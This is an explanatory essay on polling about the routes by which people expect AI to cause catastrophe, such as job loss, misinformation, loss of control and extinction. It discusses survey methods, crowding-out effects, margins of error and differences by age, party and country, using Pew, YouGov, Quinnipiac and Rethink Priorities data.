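# How imagined pathways to AI catastrophe differ by age, gender, education, politics and country

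## What counts as an imagined pathway to AI catastrophe, and how do researchers find out?

An imagined pathway to AI catastrophe is the chain of events by which a person expects artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to disaster. For example, someone might expect machines to take over office work, the people they replace to fall into poverty, and that poverty to lead to unrest. Pollsters have asked the public about AI for years, but they have mostly asked how worried people are. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rises from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, with nearly all of the rise between 2022 and 2023. These figures don't show what those adults think will go wrong.

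Two neighbours might both tell a pollster that they are very worried about AI. One, a bookkeeper at a haulage firm, expects software to take her job within a few years, then the other jobs in her office, then most office jobs in town. She doubts the town would stay peaceful for long after that. The other expects power companies to let an AI system run the grid. He thinks that one winter it will stop obeying its operators and nobody will manage to switch it off. The two have the same level of concern, meaning how worried a person is about AI overall, whatever they expect to go wrong. But their pathways have almost nothing in common, and a policy that reassured one would do little for the other.

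Salience is how high AI ranks among the issues a person cares about. Someone may believe that AI could kill millions and still vote on rents and hospital waiting times. Some evidence for this gap comes from responses to a statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, which held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs polls, found that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked people who disagreed to explain why. The most common theme, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change. A person can give that answer and still think the danger from AI is real, but the closed question recorded only that they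 disagreed.

Existential risk, a term people use loosely, is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives the scholarly definition, which covers both the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A well-known 2023 survey of AI researchers included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A world in which everyone survives but human decisions have no effect would qualify. Most people have never had a reason to distinguish extinction from existential risk, so the same person may give different answers in polls about each.

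### The main families of pathway

The answers that people give about AI fall into roughly seven families:

- Mass job loss. AI does paid work more cheaply than people can, and unemployment leads on to poverty or unrest.
- Surveillance and authoritarian control. Governments or companies use AI to watch and sort people until opposition becomes impossible.
- Misinformation. Fake text, pictures and video spread until people can no longer agree on what is true, and elections or public institutions fail.
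- Misuse by criminals or states. Somebody turns AI on other people deliberately, through fraud, cyberattacks, weapons or engineered disease.
- Dependence and cognitive atrophy. People hand their thinking over to machines, and human skill declines for want of use.
- Loss of control. AI systems act against human wishes, and people can no longer stop or correct them.
- Extinction. AI ends the human species, by whatever route.

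Researchers find some of these pathways almost everywhere they ask. GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an international poll in June, listed job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". People often describe cognitive atrophy in plainer words. The technology site Stuff quotes a 21-year-old student in rural Uganda as saying, "Slowly by slowly, AI is making us dumb."

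The list mixes different stages in a chain of events. Job loss and misinformation come early, loss of control usually comes somewhere in the middle, and extinction comes at the end. So it is quite possible that a respondent who answers "jobs" and one who answers "extinction" have the same story in mind.

People also combine the families. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, who use "P(doom)" as slang for the probability of catastrophe. One participant thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that a rogue AI would cause it. This expert thought the real source was "slow structural harms to society" that accumulate, such as fake news that destroys a common view of the world, automation that deepens inequality, and autonomous weapons that bring more military confrontation. This is one expert's written answer, but it shows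 what a pathway looks like when somebody writes one down, with several harms and some account of how they add up.

### Four ways of asking

Researchers have four main instruments for getting at such beliefs, and each of them captures a different part of the chain.

In free recall, respondents answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people in the UK named the three things they considered most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. The method's great strength is that anyone who mentions AI already had it in mind. Its weakness is that an omission is hard to interpret, since a person who names nuclear war, climate change and disease may think AI the fourth most likely cause or may never have considered it. The answer "AI" is also barely a pathway, because the question already specifies extinction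 and the respondent adds only a cause, without explaining how it would lead to that outcome.

Open answers also vary a great deal in quality. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) used open questions with 300 Americans from Prolific, an opt-in panel of volunteers who answer online surveys. Its organisers warned that some participants had not taken every question seriously and that some answers contradicted themselves, and they did not think the headline 24% was very meaningful on its own. Researchers then have to code the answers, which means sorting them into categories, by hand or with a language model. One answer may receive several codes. The Ugandan student's remark would fit easily under cognitive atrophy, but "It will take over" is harder to code because it could mean taking over jobs, decisions or the world.

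With a closed list, the researcher writes the items, and respondents pick from them or rate each one. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) discusses a poll in which people rated their concern about extinction from each of several threats. For AI, 46% were "concerned" or "very concerned". 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, found the figure surprisingly high and qualified it with "if we take the results at face value", which seems right. Everyone sees the same items, so researchers can easily compare men with women or Kenya with Japan. A list can also reveal fears that people hold but would not have thought to mention. But some people who tick an item are meeting the idea for the first time, and ticking takes so little effort that an anxious person can tick every item.

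Forced-choice questions make respondents pick one option over another, which reveals an order of priority that ratings can hide. One question in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, asked whether AI will create new jobs or eliminate existing ones. In the United States 67% expected it to eliminate jobs, and in Canada 68%. But respondents can choose only among the stories that the researcher thought of, and a single option may combine several. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which surveyed AI models rather than people, asks for the primary cause of an existential catastrophe and allows four answers: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks or rogue AI. The description of the "AI race" covers both armies whose automated weapons spiral out of control and companies that automate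 labour until society depends on their machines. The bookkeeper in the example above might well choose it, but so might a retired general who fears automated weapons and not automated labour, and the results would record the same answer for both.

Long interviews are the best way to learn how people think one event would lead to the next, because the interviewer can keep asking "and then what?" Researchers seldom use them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 8.4% on interviews. Interviews are slow and expensive, which until recently kept the samples small.

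Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, avoided the cost of human interviewers by having the model conduct the interviews. For *What 81,000 people*, it invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. They talked about what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what scared them. According to AI Native Landscape, a secondary summary of the results, the most common concern was unreliable answers (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), human autonomy (21.9%) and cognitive atrophy (16.3%). Existential risk came up in 6.7% of interviews.

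The respondents were users of one company's product who had accepted an invitation, so they do not represent any country's population, and people who avoid AI out of fear are presumably scarce among them. According to the summary, the interviewer and the coder were both models from that company, and the percentages should be treated as directional. The percentages also don't show how participants connected their concerns, which matters for studying pathways. The average participant raised 2.3 distinct concerns. Someone whose interview was coded "jobs" and "autonomy" may have explained how the first leads to the second, or may have mentioned them ten minutes apart with no connection in mind. The coding doesn't record that difference, so researchers would need to read the transcripts to find it.

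### Worry about a harm is not a forecast of catastrophe

Nearly all the evidence about what groups of people fear from AI is limited because most polls record worry about a harm, not a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. A person may expect AI to destroy a great many jobs without expecting anything worse than a bad decade. An answer about job loss, surveillance, misinformation or any other harm is therefore evidence about catastrophe only when the respondent links the two. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI cites, 53% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect by 2035 on people's capacity to think about their own thinking, but we can't tell from this result how many of them regard the loss as a disaster for humanity and how many regard it as a pity.

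The academic literature does not fill the gap. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, was almost absent from the empirical studies. Many stories about loss of control and extinction begin with that kind of AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that little is yet understood about how the public perceives the risks of even the chatbots and image generators that people already use. For that study, researchers wrote scenarios based on real incidents and showed them to 960 Americans to see which failures they could recognise.

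### What a ranking of worried countries leaves out

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the best-known recent international study, illustrates the difficulty. It reports a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through a randomly recruited online panel in Australia. In June, 5,023 members of Pew's own randomly recruited panel in the United States answered the question about concern. All the samples are nationally representative, which is not guaranteed with an opt-in panel.

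The central question was whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. The United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were mainly concerned, at 50% each. South Korea had the lowest, at 16%, and India had 19%.

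News outlets ranked countries by these results. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) put the US first, though it added that Italy had tied. Australia was one point lower, at 49%, a gap smaller than the US sample's margin of error of 1.6 points. The margin is wider for subgroups, such as Americans under 30 (4.2 points). A low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that people are unconcerned. In South Korea, 61% chose the middle answer, so few people were mainly concerned but most were concerned to some extent. In India, 26% gave no answer, and more than a third had never heard or read anything about AI.

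The survey was designed to measure a general feeling, and it did so well. Its other published questions covered how much people had heard about AI and whom they trusted to regulate it, but no question covered what they expected to happen. Italians and Americans could both be at 50% even if one country feared unemployment and the other feared machines that nobody can switch off. The general feeling people report also depends on how the pollster asks about it. For example, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports a Gallup poll of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern.

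Pew's next international survey did ask about an expected harm. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) covers 37 countries and includes questions on jobs and economic inequality. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. The figure was 76% in South Korea, the least worried country the year before, and no country's was higher. A guess based on the 2025 ranking would have put South Korea last, though South Koreans may have become more worried in the year between the surveys.

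## How far do group differences depend on the way the question is asked?

Groups within a single country can switch rank when the question changes, as South Korea did between Pew's two surveys. In Britain, 9% of adults named AI as a likely cause of human extinction when Rethink Priorities let them answer in their own words. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), 17% chose AI from a list. When YouGov asked about AI alone, 75% were concerned that it could pose a threat to humanity.

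The three polls date from 2024, 2023 and 2025, and a threat to humanity need not mean extinction, but British opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two years. If changing the question can multiply a national figure by eight, it can easily produce a gap of a few points between men and women, or between the voters of two parties.

### What 1,452 Britons wrote down

The 9% comes from a free-recall survey on Prolific, which ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024 and asked people to list up to three likely causes of extinction. Of the 1,496 people who began it, Rethink Priorities kept 1,452, after removing those who lived in Northern Ireland, failed an attention check or typed nonsense. Each person earned 30 pence for about two minutes' work. People learned the topic only after opening the survey, which should have kept out those with a special interest in extinction.

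GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, sorted the answers into 18 categories of cause, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. It also rated how well each answer fitted its category and, in a second pass, judged whether the category was right. A human coder then reviewed and corrected the sorting.

After weighting, climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Cosmic events such as asteroids were at 25%, natural disasters at 10% and AI at 9%. Earlier surveys with a similar open question had found 7% for AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

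The researchers compared groups using logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic shifts the odds of an answer while the others stay the same. They found very little difference in how often groups named AI. Men tended to name it more often than women did, but the estimate was also compatible with no difference. Education made no visible difference. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to name AI most, which surprised the researchers because the party's 2024 manifesto had not raised concerns about it.

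The firmer differences all concerned dangers other than AI. Men named nuclear weapons more often than women did, and climate change less often. People with more education also named nuclear weapons more often, and older people named climate change less often. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were more likely to name climate change than Conservative and Reform voters, and people who had not voted seemed especially unlikely to name it.

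### Reading a coefficient

Rethink Priorities gives one of its coefficients as a number, −0.07 for age and climate change, and plots the rest on charts. The coefficient means that for every five years of age, the logarithm of the odds of naming climate change (the chance of naming it divided by the chance of not naming it) falls by 0.07, so the odds fall by about 7%.

Someone with a 58% chance of naming climate change, the same as the national figure, has odds of 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.38. The logarithm of the odds falls by 0.07 for every five years of age, so for a person 20 years older it is lower by 4 × 0.07 = 0.28. This multiplies the odds by e^−0.28, or about 0.76, which brings them to 1.04. The chance is then 1.04 ÷ 2.04, or about 51%. That is seven points lower over 20 years, and the same calculation over 40 years gives a fall of about 14 points.

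When an answer is rare, a coefficient of the same size changes the percentage of people who give it by much less. If age had this same effect on naming AI, and one person had a 9% chance of naming it, a similar person 20 years older would have about a 7% chance. An ordinary poll can't detect a difference of two points. So when a survey finds big gaps between groups on climate change and none on AI, part of the reason may be that few people in any group mention AI.

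### Why a list nearly doubles the figure

Most causes got higher percentages in free recall than on YouGov's list. Climate change, for example, got 58% in free recall and 38% on the list. The main reason is probably that people gave more answers in free recall, which pushes percentages up. About 90% of the free-recall respondents gave exactly three causes, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two on average. AI, however, got a lower percentage in free recall (9%) than on the list (17%).

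Rethink Priorities offers two explanations and calls both speculative. People may not think of extinction by AI until somebody suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it unprompted but feel silly writing it down, and seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. A gap between groups in free recall shows which group already had AI in mind if the first explanation is right, but could just show which group is more easily embarrassed if the second is.

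The polls are also hard to compare because the free-recall question set a limit of 100 years, YouGov's list question set no limit, and the polls were more than a year apart. Answers to this kind of question can change quickly. On the British list, AI rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in 2023. YouGov reported at the time that nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% on the same list after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

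Ratings of concern are also hard to interpret. Somebody might say they are "very concerned" about extinction because they think it likely, or because they think it would be terrible however unlikely it is. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will end the human race, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Questions about likelihood get lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of US registered voters two months later in which 27% called extinction because of AI likely.

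Asking how likely a danger is can produce a different ranking from asking how concerned people are about it. In a 2023 YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably some believers don't think it would be bad. A religious group and a secular one could therefore give similar answers to one question and very different answers to the other.

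One American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on the list. A group with many such people will score high on AI, but also on asteroids and alien invasion, so its AI score reflects its general level of concern rather than the pathway it imagines. It would be fairer to compare groups by whether they rate AI above or below the other causes.

### Crowding out

When a pollster allows only three answers, respondents may leave out a danger they believe in because they have already chosen three others, an effect known as crowding out.

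In an invented example, a pollster asks 100 voters from each of two parties, the Blues and the Greys, to name three threats. Everyone names nuclear war and a pandemic. For the third threat, 60 Blues and 10 Greys name climate change. Of the remaining voters, one in five in each party names AI (8 of 40 Blues and 18 of 90 Greys), and the rest name an asteroid.

The pollster would report that Greys are more than twice as likely to fear AI. But suppose that one in five of the climate voters would also have written AI if given a fourth space. Then 20 voters in each party fear AI, and a separate question about it would have found no difference.

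Rethink Priorities suggests that something like this may explain its Reform result. Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, and somewhat less likely to name pandemics, which left many of them free to name a less obvious risk. Another poll gives some support to the point about climate change. Shawcroft notes in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* that when YouGov offered a list in January 2025, Reform voters thought an asteroid strike more likely than climate change to cause extinction.

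Rethink Priorities also proposes testing whether Reform voters still stand out when people rate each risk separately. An older British survey comes close to running this test on Conservative and Labour voters. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) gave 1,747 adults the usual list and let them choose up to three threats. 10% of Conservative voters and 6% of Labour voters chose AI, while 30% and 61% chose climate change. YouGov then asked the same people, taking each threat separately, whether the government should be making contingency plans for it. For robots and AI, 39% of Conservative voters and 43% of Labour voters said yes. The Conservative lead disappeared once people no longer had to choose between AI and other threats, as crowding out would predict. The test is imperfect because a person can fear something without wanting a government plan for it.

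The American evidence looks similar at first. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 US adults its list of extinction causes. Nuclear war was the most common choice (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%), AI (16%) and a volcano or tsunami (15%). Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did, and climate change far less often. Six weeks later, YouGov (2025) asked 1,101 adults the same question in a survey about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world.

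| Share choosing each cause | AI, August | AI, September | Climate change, August | Climate change, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 16% | 12% | 34% | 35% |
| Men | 16% | 12% | 33% | 31% |
| Women | 17% | 12% | 35% | 39% |
| Aged 18–29 | 21% | 11% | 49% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 11% | 9% | 26% | 34% |
| Democrats | 12% | 9% | 56% | 59% |
| Republicans | 18% | 9% | 12% | 11% |

By September the party gap on AI had gone, although the gap on climate change was as wide as ever. If crowding out reliably made Republicans more likely than Democrats to choose AI, the AI gap should have lasted too. Crowding out may also be weaker on this list than in the British free-recall study, because it can only affect people who used all three of their choices. Many didn't, since the August percentages add up to about 2.2 choices per Democrat and 2.0 per Republican.

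The party gap was reversed on a separate rating question. YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, against 37% of Republicans. Respondents did not have to choose between dangers, so crowding out could not have affected their answers. But the question did not name AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of other technologies, such as nuclear weapons.

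### Small groups and wide margins

The August gap between the parties may be due to chance in who was sampled. The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for this chance, and pollsters usually set it to capture the true figure 19 times out of 20. For a simple random sample, it is ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked.

Suppose 9% of a subgroup of 200 people name AI. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200), or about 4 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 13%. Comparing two such subgroups involves sampling error in both, which multiplies the margin by √2, to about 5.6 points. To reduce that to 3 points, a pollster would need about 700 people in each group, and most polls that report results for women, graduates or people under 30 have far fewer.

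Weighting widens the margins further. A simple random sample of 1,128 people would have a margin of 2.9 points, but YouGov gives 3.8 for its August poll because it gave some respondents a weight of about 5 and others a weight of 0.05. Widening the margin for the party gap in the same proportion gives about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point Republican lead on AI.

The fall among Americans under 30, from 21% to 11%, is harder to explain by chance. It exceeds the margin of error for the change, which is about 8 points with just under 300 young people in each poll. But YouGov's tables cover 13 possible answers for about 20 groups, and with so many comparisons, a few changes will exceed their margins by chance. Questions about the Book of Revelation may also have made young people think of other endings. Under-30s chose a volcano or tsunami nearly twice as often in September as in August,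 which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The Reform result also appears to rest on very few people. When the polling company Verian (2026) weighted a British AI survey to match the 2024 election, Reform voters made up 8% of adults. In a sample of 1,452, that would be about 116 people. If they named AI at the same 9% rate as everybody else, ten or eleven of them would do so, and another five would raise the rate to 13%. Rethink Priorities was right to advise caution, and a bigger sample is needed before anyone bases a theory of right-wing fear of AI on this result.

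### Coders, translators and volunteers

Margins of error cover only chance variation in who is sampled, but group differences can also arise from how answers are sorted into categories. In the British study, "nuclear war" and plain "war" went into separate categories. People who gave one answer seldom gave the other, probably because they felt they had already covered it. Men and people with more education were more likely to name nuclear weapons. They may worry more about them, or they may just be more inclined to write "nuclear war" where others write "war". Running the analysis again with the two categories combined would help to show which. The coding of AI has the same weakness, since "robots" counted as AI but "technology" did not.

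Language models make it easy to code thousands of answers, but the results depend heavily on the definitions they use. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the leaders of AI companies, and 20% raised "long term existential risk". In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, the figure was 6.7%. YouGov's category included AI escaping human control, but also changing power dynamics, the use of AI as a weapon and large-scale harm to societies, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that its panel was three times as fearful. In one remark that YouGov published under this heading, the speaker predicts that AI will affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, without mentioning extinction or any other harm.

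A broad category affects every group, so it need not distort the comparison between them. Errors that affect every group equally tend to shrink real differences. If a model misses half of all references to AI, a gap between 12% and 6% becomes one between 6% and 3%, which is much harder to detect. Errors that affect only one group are worse, because they create a difference where there was none. For instance, a model that misreads teenage slang would make teenagers look less worried than their parents. Rethink Priorities thought its model sorted very well but had not formally measured its accuracy, so it kept the human check. Checking accuracy within each group would be better still.

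Translation can also create apparent differences between countries. The French word *contrôle* can mean inspection as well as command, so a French respondent who complains of a *manque de contrôle* over AI may want stricter regulators or may fear that nobody can stop AI. If the translator writes "lack of control", the coder may well file the answer under loss of control, and French respondents will appear more afraid of rogue AI than they are. Closed lists of answers avoid this coding problem, but a translator still has to choose a word for "concerned", and fewer people will agree with a stronger word.

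Measured group differences also depend on who answers. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* used a panel recruited by random sampling, but Prolific and YouGov rely on volunteers. Weighting can correct the share of pensioners in a volunteer sample, but it can't make those pensioners typical. People over 70 who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. If so, surveying them will understate any age difference that comes from unfamiliarity with technology. Non-voters present a similar problem. They were 27% of Verian's respondents and 46% after weighting, so the minority of non-voters who answer surveys had to represent the many who don't.

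Interviews conducted by an AI also miss people who would rather not talk to one, and YouGov acknowledges that its interviewees do not represent the nation. In its ordinary polls, 26% of Americans and 37% of British adults said that they never use AI. If more women than men stay away because they distrust the technology, the women who remain will resemble the men, and the results will hide a real difference. Comparisons between countries can also hide real differences, or show false ones. If a chatbot is popular with all kinds of office workers in one country but used almost only by students and programmers in another, an apparent national difference may be a difference between occupations.

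## Do younger and older people expect different things to go wrong?

In 2024, young Americans were less likely than middle-aged ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but by June 2026 they were about as likely to. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Among people aged 50 to 64, the figure rose only from 69% to 72%. The 12-point rise among the young is too large to attribute to chance, since the sample of 3,488 people should give a margin of error of about 5 points for adults under 30, and about 7 points for a change between two such surveys.

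The answers to Pew's question about general concern follow a different pattern.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The oldest group is the most concerned about AI and the least likely to expect job losses. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by nine points while the share expecting job losses held steady or rose a little. If concern about AI were mostly about jobs, the two figures should move together. Older people are probably worried about something else as well, but these two questions don't show what it is.

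### Who is gloomiest about jobs?

Pew's figures show young adults level with the middle-aged, but of two other polls from 2026, one shows them more pessimistic about jobs and the other less. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, 67% of Gen X, 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation, who were born between 1928 and 1945. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs within ten years, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59.

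Quinnipiac counts people born from 1997 to 2008 as Gen Z, and the adults among them are almost exactly the adults under 30, so the difference doesn't come from how the pollsters drew the age groups. The wording of the questions may matter more. Pew and Gallup asked about the number of jobs in the country, whereas Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities for people", which someone looking for a first job might well take to mean vacancies. Chance could also account for some of the difference. If Gen Z made up a fifth of Quinnipiac's sample, the margin of error for that group would be about 7 points, and its 10-point lead over millennials would be at most slightly larger than chance could produce.

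The steady decline across five generations is harder to dismiss. It is partly due to older people more often giving no answer, as about 10% of the Silent Generation did, compared with 3% of Gen Z. Leaving those people out raises the figures to about 63% for the Silent Generation and 84% for Gen Z, which narrows the gap from 24 points to about 20.

In all three polls, young people quickly became gloomier. Gallup's figure for adults under 30 was 62% in 2025, so it rose 13 points in a year, and the share who thought AI would create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. It is less clear that young people are now the gloomiest age group.

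They also seem less worried about the jobs they already have. Briefly's *30% of Americans worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete* reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 26% of Gen Z workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, against 34% of millennials. Only 7% of Gen Z were very concerned, about half the millennial share. The groups are small, so the gap may not be real, but it would make sense. A 22-year-old who waits tables while applying for office work has little reason to fear that AI will take her current job, though she may fear that the office job won't exist.

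Answers to a question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) support this distinction for adults in general. Among people in work, 22% were worried about AI's impact on their current job, while 35% of people who had not retired were worried about its impact on their future career. Younger people usually have more of their career ahead of them to worry about.

Young people may also believe that AI has already begun to take jobs. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 thought that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes research suggesting that the actual share is smaller. Graduates whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether AI, high interest rates or a weak CV is responsible, and they may blame AI because it is the explanation in the news.

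### Harms other than job loss

Young Americans object to military AI much more than older ones do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Gen Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. Opposition to the military using AI for surveillance for security purposes also declined with age, from 58% in Gen Z to 49% among millennials, 37% in Gen X, 36% among boomers and 29% in the Silent Generation.

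The age gap on automated targeting is larger than any in the same poll's figures on jobs. But a person can oppose automated targeting on principle without expecting a disaster, and some of the gap may reflect party rather than views about AI, since younger Americans are less likely to be Republicans.

Young people are also more pessimistic about how AI affects people's minds and relationships. Pew reports from its earlier work that adults under 30 are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, and that they largely expect it to reduce creativity and human connection. Most of them use chatbots, and they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say they help it. This concern about their own habits comes close to a fear of cognitive atrophy.

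In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI had been good for healthcare and medicine, compared with 34% of those under 30. The concern that Pew found among older people is therefore unlikely to be mainly about healthcare. Older people may be more hopeful about AI in medicine because they tend to see doctors more often.

### Extinction

Younger Americans were once much more concerned than older ones that AI would cause human extinction. In April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. An earlier YouGov poll that month, with more than 20,000 respondents, also found a strong age effect.

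Younger people were more concerned than older people about human extinction in general, not just about AI causing it. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked the same people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 62% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s said they were concerned. These figures were almost the same as those for AI. The age gap was also about as wide for climate change, asteroids, alien invasion, an act of God and a worldwide inability to have children.

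Younger adults also thought humanity might end sooner. YouGov found that 30% of adults under 30 considered this at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The gap was smaller when the question covered a longer period.

Nuclear weapons and world war were the exceptions, as concern about them did not differ by age. This is evidence against the idea that young people simply say they are concerned about anything on a list. Perhaps people who remember the Cold War already believe a nuclear war could happen, whereas AI and climate change became prominent dangers later in their lives.

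The same pattern appears when YouGov compares people by how much they use AI. Of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. Young people use AI more than old people do, so the age gap and the AI-use gap could be the same gap. Testing this would require comparing young and old people who use AI equally often.

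The newer evidence for an age gap is weaker. On YouGov's list of extinction causes, adults under 30 led those aged 65 and over by ten points on AI in August 2025, but by only two points six weeks later. The 2023 gap may still exist because of crowding out, but these results show that younger people don't consistently rank AI higher on the list than older people do.

Older people have probably become more concerned since 2023. A September poll in the same series as the March one, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. People aged 65 and over are a little more than a fifth of American adults. If only 30% of them were concerned, as in 2023, about 85% of younger adults would have to be concerned to produce that total, which is possible but unlikely. The comparison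 is rough, since it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it will end the human race.

### Nervous and excited at once

People sometimes describe the young as both the most nervous about AI and the most excited by it. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can feel nervous and excited at once. The polling company Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately. In its *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries said that products using AI made them excited, and 52% said such products made them nervous. The two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of people must have said both.

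Quinnipiac also asked Americans about excitement and concern in separate questions, so the same arithmetic can be applied to each generation. Among millennials, 41% were excited and 81% were concerned, so at least 22% were both. For Gen Z, the figures were 35% and 78%, so at least 13% were both. For the Silent Generation, they were 20% and 72%, which add up to less than 100%, so possibly nobody was both.

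In that poll, millennials fit the description better than Gen Z did. They were the most excited generation and the second most concerned, one point behind boomers. Gen Z was no more concerned than most other generations, even though it was the most pessimistic about job opportunities.

A group can also look both nervous and excited because its members disagree. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, people placed their feelings about AI on a single scale, so each person could choose only one position. Among under-30s, 9% felt very positive and 22% very negative, compared with 2% and 18% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people were more likely to choose either extreme, though only the difference at the positive end is large enough to rely on. An average would hide this disagreement among the young.

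Young people are becoming less excited about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (Axios, 2026) reports that in a survey Gallup ran with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, the share of Gen Z who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%.

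### Gen Z outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and young people elsewhere can feel very differently. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* uses an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets from July and August 2025. In the United States and India, 40% of Gen Z called the dangers of AI a "very serious" problem, compared with 13% in China and Italy and 12% in Japan. With perhaps 200 Gen Z respondents in each country, the margin of error is about 7 points, so small differences between countries mean little, but the gap between the United States and China is too large to be sampling error.

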